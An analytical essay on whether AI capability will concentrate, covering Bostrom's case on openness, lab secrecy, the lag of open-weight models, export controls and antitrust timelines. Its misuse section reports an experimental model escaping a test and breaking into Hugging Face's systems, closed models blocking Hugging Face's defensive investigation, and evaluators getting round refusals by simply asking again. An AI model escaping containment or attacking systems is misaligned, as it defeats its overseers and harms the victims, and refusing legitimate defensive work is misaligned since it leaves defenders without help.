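Bostrom makes an exception for a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has plenty of hardware for very advanced AI and lacks only the final algorithm. In that case, he argues, openness would make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future.

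His reasoning is that secrecy favours large groups, because each group must find every important idea by itself. He illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of r per year, and building the AI takes k such ideas. Someone who works alone for y years has a probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

of finding each idea, and p^k of finding all of them. For a group of n researchers, the probability of finding each idea is

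q = 1 − e^(−rny),

so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

Suppose ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members. The lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea, and the group has a 63% chance. If the AI requires five ideas and nobody shares any, the group has about a 10% chance of finding them all, while the lone researcher's chance is roughly one in 130,000. If four of the ideas are already public, the group's chance rises to 63% and the lone researcher's to 9.5%, which cuts the group's advantage from a factor of about 13,000 to less than seven. If a hundred people are each working alone, the odds are ten to one that one of them will find the last idea before the group does.

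The winner would still need hardware to run the AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so there would be no shortage if a new idea made advanced AI far cheaper. But a few people could keep the advantage only if they owned enough hardware or could rent it without revealing the idea. The high cost of frontier training suggests that compute is scarce and that the exception doesn't apply in late 2026, though a much more efficient method could quickly change that.

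### What a close race costs

Bostrom also argues that openness has serious drawbacks. Suppose a developer has built a very capable system and needs six months to design and test controls for it. With a one-year lead, it can stop to do this and still be ahead. With a lead of about four months, roughly what Claude Fable 5.2 had at its release, stopping could let a less careful developer overtake it. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate controls.

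Safety may also reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race would probably lose by choosing it. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower system for a while and try to make it faster or reach an agreement with others.

Having many powerful actors may remain a problem after the race is over. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, whether it represents many people or only a few. Openness makes a singleton less likely. He worries that, without one, some technology will eventually make attack much cheaper than defence. His example is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make, devastating to the natural environment and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more independent actors can make it, the more likely one of them is to release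 it, perhaps by accident or while attempting blackmail.

Bostrom doubts that many AI systems, built by different developers, would keep one another in check, as some people hope. He points out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness might also lead developers to use the same code, so their systems could all have the same flaw.

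Bostrom judged that the effects of a closer race were probably bad overall from the viewpoint of someone mainly concerned with existential risks such as human extinction. He thought openness was more attractive to people who prioritise those alive today, because it might bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely. He also supported openness about safety methods and developers' goals. Outsiders may notice dangers that a project's own staff have persuaded themselves to ignore.

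Konwinski gives outside scrutiny much more weight. He argues that medicine and aviation progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes, and that AI safety needs the same broad participation. This is persuasive for mistakes that people can study and repair, but Bostrom is worried about a mistake that nobody would get a chance to correct. But Bostrom's argument for a large lead works only if the leader would use the time for safety, and a company without close rivals might still be in a hurry to make money.

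Bostrom considered whether developers could publish freely now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. He saw that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its past openness is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI.

### How open the leading developers still are

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had become more restrictive about publishing its research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as describing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing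 the transformer papers now. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

According to the blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the process helps researchers by telling them early what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. All these accounts depend on the same newspaper report. The two sides don't really contradict each other, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would most help a competitor. A six-month embargo is also longer than the typical lead at the frontier, so a rival that waited for the paper might still be using the old method when the leader released its next model.

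The documents that accompany new models have also become less informative. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size.

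*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to economic effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney both scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

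Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. They also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, therefore advises care in comparing the two years. The new indicators could easily account for falls of two points at Amazon, five at Anthropic and six at Google. They seem less likely to explain all of the falls of 29 points at Meta and 37 at Mistral, a French developer. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

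But the index is a poor guide to whether rivals can catch up, because a company can earn points for its usage policies as well as for describing its methods. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged only 30. Yet DeepSeek's technical reports have probably done more to spread frontier methods than IBM's nearly complete disclosures.

Developers that release a model's weights usually withhold part of the recipe for training it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Other researchers can run and adapt these models but can't repeat the training.

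### What universities can still contribute

Universities have a stronger tradition of publishing than companies do, but they now produce hardly any leading models. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI selects these models by hand, so the count is incomplete, but a different selection would be unlikely to reverse the imbalance.

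Konwinski complains that the universities behind many of the breakthroughs in AI can barely get access to the systems that companies have built on them. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. He concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but hopes this scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook.

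Researchers have developed important ideas on small budgets. Google trained the largest model in the original transformer paper in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a recent model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These results don't show that the two models are equally capable in general, and the institute may have needed many experiments to find the right data.

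It is less clear how much of today's progress could come from small experiments. A university can discover methods that help small and large models alike. Other methods may make little difference until a model is very large, so a laboratory without much compute could test one, see no benefit and abandon it. If many important methods are like this, the developer with the most compute will tend to lead in ideas too, and universities' publications will do less to help its rivals.

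### How DeepSeek reproduced a reasoning model

A rival can release the same kind of model within months even if the leader withholds its method. OpenAI released the first o1 models on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the training method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

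The investor Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, says R1 surpassed o1, as his report had predicted an open model would. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's research, reports only that R1 briefly drew level with the leading American models in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On either account, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months from the release of the first o1 models, and only about six weeks from the full version in December 2024.

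R1 is a poor test of how long a rival would need to rediscover a method from nothing, because OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning worked, which narrowed the search a great deal. DeepSeek also had the expertise to use this hint. It had published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics in early 2024 and may already have been working towards something similar. It might also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. A developer that used a new model only for its own research, and announced nothing, would give its rivals much less help.

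DeepSeek's paper also meant that nobody else had to repeat the work. A single capable follower that publishes can therefore reveal to everyone what a leader kept secret. But the leaders kept improving their models, and by March 2026, according to @IT, closed reasoning models again led the best open ones by 3.3% on Chatbot Arena.

### When compute is scarce or the leader stops publishing

Publication helps most when followers have nearly as much compute as the leader, because then they mainly lack methods. The few companies near the frontier are roughly in this position. If Google published an important new method, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably use it within months. A university or small start-up could read the same paper and still be unable to train a comparable model, though it might build a cheaper and somewhat worse one. Open research could therefore keep three or four companies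 level for years without letting anyone else join them. That would prevent a capability monopoly, but very few companies would control advanced AI.

Suppose that, in the starting case of the simple model of the lead, half of the followers' catching up comes from reading the leader's research. If the leader stops publishing, its lead doubles from four months to eight, but hiring and copying still prevent it from growing indefinitely. If being ahead also makes the leader faster, however, ending publication could be enough to remove that limit.

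A leader would have the strongest reason to stop publishing when it found something valuable enough to give it a monopoly. Its rivals could keep sharing their work to help one another, as DeepSeek did with R1, but this would help the leader too.

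## Whether freely downloadable models keep capability spread out

Releasing a model's weights spreads capability more directly than publishing a paper, because the people who download them don't have to train anything. The best open-weight models of 2026 are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Nearly all of them come from China, whose government is now deciding how freely developers may release them abroad.

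### What a release contains

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can train it further for a particular task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer can't later change or retire a model that someone relies on.

*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that people who download a model get one finished model but usually not the training data or code behind it. They may also have to accept legal conditions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets people use and modify its Kimi K3 model, but TechInformed reports that some businesses offering it as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

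A release also doesn't include the chips needed to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A person with one graphics card has to use a much smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, according to its topic page *Open-weight models*.

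Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. AISI's list of what the developer permanently gives up includes the ability to monitor use, ban users and repair safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

This permanence also makes open weights attractive as a barrier to monopoly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. Such an order to a developer could not have cut foreign companies off from a model they had already downloaded.

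### How far open models trail closed ones

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

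This test is generous because an open model can pass it and still probably be worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out.

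The average gap of eight points (90% confidence interval seven to 11) also suggests a lag of about six months, because the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year.

Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, or about seven points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag may have grown slightly since then, but a change from seven points to eight is well within the margin of error. Individual lags can also be much longer than the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

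Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. The leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models.

AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills in two ways. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It also had them attack simulated computer networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

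| Source | What it measured | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
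| National Law Review, reporting a US government evaluation | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other capabilities. It also doesn't assume that open models will keep up with the unusually large improvement that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

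Early evidence suggests that freely downloadable models do not yet keep capability spread out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that in July Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the best closed models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also gives little reason to think that the cyber gap is about to close.

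### Who releases weights, and why

Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all current open language models by July 2026, according to the newsletter Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The strongest have come from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Mistral in France has released weights since 2023. Google and OpenAI have also released some, such as Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, but they sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

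National Law Review reports that the Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for roughly 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them.

Giving away an expensive model can still make business sense. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue in return for trust, worldwide adoption and a recognised brand, which companies that are behind need more than the leaders do. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers, and the model's licence gives the company a claim on some of the larger businesses that host it.

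Chip makers benefit from open models because every copy needs hardware. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with AI developers to expand access to open models. Governments may also have motives for supporting them. China's president, Xi Jinping, restated the country's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in July, according to *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, an episode of the Trivium China podcast.

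A large company might also release weights to hurt its competitors, since customers will pay less for a closed model if a free one is nearly as good. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a few established companies to dominate AI, because newcomers can copy ideas but can't easily obtain the computing power, private data and other assets needed to use them. They think the most likely exception, and the best hope for open AI, is a single "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against its rivals. It might do so to improve its products in neighbouring markets, attract scarce researchers or influence the industry's standards.

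Their candidate in 2024 was Meta, though they doubted that it would keep releasing freely downloadable models under competitive pressure. They were right to doubt it, since Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. That spring, Alibaba also kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons.

Yet strong open models kept appearing after both companies changed course. DeepSeek released V4 Pro later in April, and Z.ai and Moonshot followed in the summer. Azoulay and colleagues therefore seem to have overestimated how much open release depended on one large company, since several much smaller ones have taken Meta's place. But the Chinese government has authority over all of them, so open release may now depend on its permission instead of Meta's strategy.

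### Restrictions in China and the United States

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading developers to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October, the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence.

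The draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. The ranking condition is so vague that it could cover a model that came tenth on one narrow test.

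The proposal may be milder than these thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect weights already released. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, but warns companies not to treat these as already in force. On 3 December, another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

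One part, which took effect immediately, requires exporters of any listed technology to register with the ministry before they export. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is still unclear exactly which activities they must register. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, and the power to delay new models matters more to the frontier than control over those already released.

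In January 2025, the United States announced a rule restricting exports of certain closed models' weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported, but withdrew it that May. By July 2026, some US policymakers were considering measures that would in effect bar Americans from using Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, which some open developers may have used to learn from closed models.

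*Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, an article from the Atlantic Council think tank, cites two letters from companies that opposed a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote that open-weight models keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies said that nearly half of the founders in a survey used such models in their products. The signatories have commercial interests, but they are probably right that a ban would help established American developers. The article also points out that a ban would be hard to define. It might or might not cover a Chinese model that an American company had improved, or one that ran entirely on American servers.

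The two kinds of restriction would affect dispersal differently. An American ban would deny the models only to law-abiding users in the United States. If China refused to license new releases, users outside China would be stuck with the existing models. If they started six months behind, they would be 18 months behind a year later unless another country's developers took over.

### Whether the lag prevents a monopoly

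A lag of about six months is short enough to prevent most lasting monopoly pricing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A developer that overcharges for those tasks now risks losing customers.

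The lag does less to prevent a capability monopoly. If only one developer could do something important and open models always matched it six months later, the developer would lose that monopoly, but by then it might have an even better model and a new monopoly. Six months could also be long enough if the developer needs to use the ability only once, such as to find secret ways into many governments' networks.

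A closed rival usually overtakes the leading developer before an open model catches up. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks, much shorter than the open models' lag. By July 2026, four closed models had completed all of The Last Ones, before any open model had. Open weights matter most if that rivalry ends, perhaps because the leading companies merge or agree not to compete. They would also matter if the US government took control of all the leading American developers. Chinese open models would then be the main source of advanced AI for people outside the US and Chinese governments.

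As in the simple model of the lead, if AI research sped up, the same delay would leave open models further behind. At ten times the present pace, open models six months behind would lack advances that would take five years at today's pace.

### When running the model becomes the scarce thing

For now, open models make advanced AI cheaper to use. One attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro performed worse.

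But more compute can get more out of the same weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten. Suppose that these are the true success rates and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance of success in each. Two attempts with the closed model give a 91% chance. Kimi K3 needs 22 attempts to reach 90%, so an owner with eleven times the compute could roughly make up for having the weaker model.

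Ten attempts are far too few to establish either rate, and repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise success. If Kimi K3's true chance of running arbitrary code in Chrome is close to zero, even a great many attempts might fail. Still, repetition helps with many valuable tasks, such as searching for a mathematical proof or a flaw in software.

If the computing power needed to run models became the main constraint, everyone could have the same weights while a few companies did most of the work with them. Open release would then move power from model developers to data centre owners. Azoulay and colleagues' argument about scarce assets supports the same conclusion, and the same reasoning may partly explain why Nvidia and Microsoft support open weights. Most new AI compute is in the United States, so even if Chinese models were freely available worldwide,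 American companies could still have far more capability than anyone else. Smaller users would keep their access to the models but could still lack the chips to run them.

### The objection from misuse

An open release gives the model to criminals and hostile governments as well as to rivals and researchers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and that code can reveal the flaw it repairs.

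Safeguards in open models have done little to prevent this kind of use. AISI got round DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could break into small, weakly defended simulated networks without human help once it had initial access. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that it could attack a well-protected company.

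Supporters of open release reply that defenders need capable models too. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The attack came from a closed developer's model, which counts against the view that keeping weights secret is enough to make AI safe.

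Closed developers could solve part of this problem by giving trusted defenders unrestricted access, but they would decide whom to trust. A small company or a government on bad terms with Washington might be refused. Anyone can use open-weight models without permission, including attackers.

A short lag helps prevent monopoly but leaves less time to prepare for misuse. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Six months may be enough to repair much of the world's important software, if its owners are quick. It would be far too short to prepare for a model that helped people make a biological weapon with no good defence, and the developer could not take that model back.

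A developer can at least postpone a release. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for cyberattack skills. A delay of a few weeks or months only slightly slows the spread of capability and gives defenders more time. But a developer would have to keep the weights closed for models with the most dangerous abilities, even though those may also be the most dangerous abilities for one actor to hold alone.

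## What competition law can forbid, and how fast

Freely downloadable models would matter most if the leading developers stopped competing with one another, which competition law exists largely to prevent. The law can stop a leading developer from buying its rivals, dividing the market with them or using contracts to shut them out. But it doesn't stop a company from pulling ahead through its own research, and cases against a dominant company usually take years.

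### The American statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a promise by two developers not to take each other's customers. Section 2 forbids a company from monopolising a market or trying to, even if it acts alone.

The Supreme Court explained in United States v. Grinnell (1966) that a company is guilty of monopolisation under section 2 if it has monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, good management or luck. Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large market share. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. A company with a smaller share can still be guilty of attempted monopolisation if it behaves improperly, intends to gain a monopoly and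 comes dangerously close to one.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from buying another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition or create a monopoly. The government can therefore challenge a merger before it causes any harm. The parties to most large deals must notify the two national enforcers, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and usually wait 30 days before completing the purchase.

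### The European rules

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, though dominance itself is legal. The article goes further than the Sherman Act in that unfairly high prices can be an abuse, but it doesn't cover a company's attempts to become dominant. Separate rules allow the European Commission to block mergers that would significantly impede effective competition.

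Under the Digital Markets Act of 2022, the Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers". They must follow a fixed set of rules, such as not favouring their own services in rankings, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that they abused a dominant position. The act's original list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no category for AI models as such.

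Fixed rules are supposed to speed up enforcement, but the Commission still has to decide to enforce them and defend its decisions in court. Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’* describes a protest, led by the institute's European branch, over reports that the Commission was delaying a fine on Alphabet, Google's parent company. In June 2026, an EU court partly sided with Meta against the Commission (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026).

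### When a company wins through research

Suppose a developer makes a large advance, uses the new model only for its own research, and keeps selling an older one that is about as good as its rivals' models. A court would first have to identify a market that the developer monopolises. Nobody can buy the secret model, so it has no sales to count, and the developer might have only a third of the sales of available models, a share that Learned Hand considered certainly too small for a monopoly.

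Even with a larger share, the developer would have done nothing improper. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court held that a company generally has no duty to share the source of its success with competitors, and that charging monopoly prices is not in itself illegal.

Aspen Skiing (1985) is a narrow exception. A company that operated three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had apparently given up profitable sales to harm its rival. A developer that stopped selling a competitor access to a model might therefore face a claim, but it would be much safer if it had never sold the model to anybody, so the exception favours secretive companies.

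European law makes it slightly easier to force a dominant company to share. Under the Court of Justice's Bronner judgment of 1998, such a company may have to share something it owns if a rival can't do business without it, refusing would eliminate all competition from that rival, and the company has no good reason to refuse. A capability monopoly might meet this standard, since nobody else can match the model. But the developer would probably answer that the model was too dangerous to share, and might be right. In 2025, the court relaxed the test for platforms that a company had built for outsiders to use as well. The stricter test would still protect a developer that built a model only for itself.

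The developer could also use its secret model to design better software, drugs or chips than anyone else, and win those markets legally. It would risk breaking the law if it protected its lead by, for example, buying promising rivals or signing exclusive contracts for most of the available chips. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their arrangement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone excluded competitors.

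In the simple model of the lead, competition law can protect the followers' own speed, f, and to some extent the catch-up rate, d. It gives no grounds for reducing the leader's speed, s, if that speed comes from better research.

If a court finds a violation or the company settles, the remedy can spread technology widely. The US government sued AT&T in 1949 over its control of the telephone equipment market. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents, nearly all of them for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that the licensing increased innovation based on those patents, mainly by young and small companies outside the telephone industry. An order to license a model's training methods could have a similar effect, but the AT&T case took seven years to settle.

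### The Google search case

United States v. Google shows how a court separates a good product from improper conduct. Judge Amit Mehta accepted that Google had built the best general search engine. He ruled against the company because it paid Apple, Samsung and others to make that engine the default on their devices, which kept rivals from reaching enough users to improve. Google spent more than $26 billion on such payments in 2021.

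| Date | Step | Months since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | DOJ and 11 states file their complaint | 0 |
| 12 September 2023 | The trial begins | 35 |
| 5 August 2024 | Judge Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained its monopoly | 45 |
| 21 April 2025 | The hearing on remedies begins | 54 |
| 2 September 2025 | Judge Mehta announces his decision on remedies | 58 |
| 5 December 2025 | He issues the final judgment | 61 |
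| January 2027 | The appeals court is due to hear arguments | About 75 |

At the remedies hearing, DOJ lawyers sought penalties that CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* called sweeping, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale and let Google keep paying for default positions. But he banned exclusive contracts, including those for Google's Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to supply competitors with some of its search data and results.

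These remedies have been slow to take effect. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge was worried about how long the preparations for sharing were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, a technical committee was still advising him on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results. The committee thought they could, with measures to block "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on the results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

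Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it competed on the merits and that such competition can never violate antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopolisation and also bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

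Google and the DOJ jointly asked the DC Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court chose January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Its decision will probably come months after that, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

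### Years of litigation and months of lead

The 61 months from complaint to final judgment are about 15 times as long as the four-month lead that Claude Fable 5.2 had at its release. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the two sides were still preparing for trial. When Judge Mehta chose his remedies, he thought competition from AI companies had changed the case, which was one of his reasons for restraint.

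A change in the market can also defeat a case. In December 2020, the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, and argument is due in January.

If rivals overtake the leading AI developer every few months, such long cases do little harm, because competition ends the developer's dominance before the court rules. Delay matters much more if the lead keeps growing. In the version of the simple model where being ahead makes the leader faster, suppose that k exceeds the catch-up rate by 0.05 and f is 0.5. A four-month lead when the government files its complaint would grow to about 285 months of ordinary progress, or nearly 24 years, by a final judgment 61 months later. The numbers are invented,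 but they show why a court could rule too late to restore competition.

Some cases go faster. The government sued Microsoft in May 1998 for protecting its Windows monopoly, and 37 months later the appeals court upheld the main finding but overturned an order to break up the company. Authorities can also ask for temporary measures. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, about two months after Meta announced them. This worked because the terms were public and easy to suspend, but a temporary order couldn't give rivals research they had never done.

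Merger control has a better chance of acting in time. The travel company Booking notified the Commission in October 2022 that it planned to buy Etraveli, a flight-booking business, and the Commission prohibited the deal less than a year later. Mondaq's *Reverse Leveraging In Merger Control* reports that the EU's General Court upheld the prohibition in September 2026. The court took almost three years, but the companies remained separate throughout. But in a dominance case, delay usually helps the company under investigation. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that in July 2026 Google lost its last appeal against a fine the Commission imposed in 2018.

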